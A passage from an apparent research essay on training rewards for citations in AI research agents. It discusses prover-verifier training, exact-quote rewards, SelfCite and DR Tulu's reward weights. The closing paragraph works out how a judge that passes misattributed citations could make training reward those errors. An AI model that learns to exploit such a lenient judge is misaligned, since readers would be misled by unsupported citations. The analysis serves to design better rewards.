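Training can also aim to shorten the reader's check. OpenAI researchers tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They rewarded a model for correct solutions that a smaller model could verify. People with limited time became better at judging the solutions, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

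For citations, the simplest equivalent is a reward for exact quotation. Software can compare a quote with the source text, so no judge model is needed and an invented quote always fails. This check shows only whether the quote is genuine, not whether it supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotes were genuine, but they often did not fully support the claim, so that model would have had almost nothing left to learn from a reward for genuine quotes.

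*SelfCite* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a quoted passage is enough to support the model's statement, without using a separate judge. It removes the cited sentences from the model's input and measures how much less likely the statement becomes, then keeps only the cited sentences and measures whether the statement stays likely. A good citation does well on both measures. They test whether the model relied on the passage, but a model can rely on a passage it has misread.

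Rewarding models for quoting sources could make their answers worse to read. Shao and colleagues treated word-for-word copying as a fault, which makes sense for a report, but Worledge and colleagues found that people check quotations faster than paraphrases. A reasonable compromise is to let the model write in its own words and put the quotation in the citation, where a reader can compare the two. DR Tulu's snippets already do part of this by pointing the reader to a passage rather than just a web page.

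### The missing minutes

None of these rewards includes the time a reader spends checking. DR Tulu's comes closest because it separates invented sources from unsupported claims, but its weights don't match the time each error wastes. Under the illustrative times used earlier for evaluations, a misattributed citation wastes far more time than an invented web page, but DR Tulu penalizes the invented source more. The larger penalty would be right only for invented sources that are slow to rule out, such as archive records.

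DR Tulu's software has a list of every snippet the searches returned, so it can delete invented IDs before they waste any of the reader's time. Yet 40% of the citation reward is for valid IDs. Once the agent has learned the format, some of that weight would do more good rewarding citations that support their claims, because readers lose most of their time checking for that support.

Nobody could time readers checking citations during training. DR Tulu's main run took 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question, or about a million answers. If each answer had 36 citations, checking them all at five minutes per citation would take about three million hours.

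Developers could instead use the average times measured for an evaluation as fixed weights. DR Tulu's judge already sorts claims into nearly the right categories. With the earlier times, a sound citation would earn 5 points, a missing one 0, an invented web page −2 and a misattributed one −15. Attaching a doubtful source would then be worse than attaching none, a distinction DR Tulu's reward doesn't make. As in an evaluation, developers would have to limit credit to claims that need a source.

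The judge's mistakes would matter more with these weights. If it passed one in five misattributed citations as sound, the average misattributed citation would score 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 15 = −11, so the model would still lose points by attaching one. If it passed four in five, the average would be +1, and training would encourage the errors that take readers longest to find.
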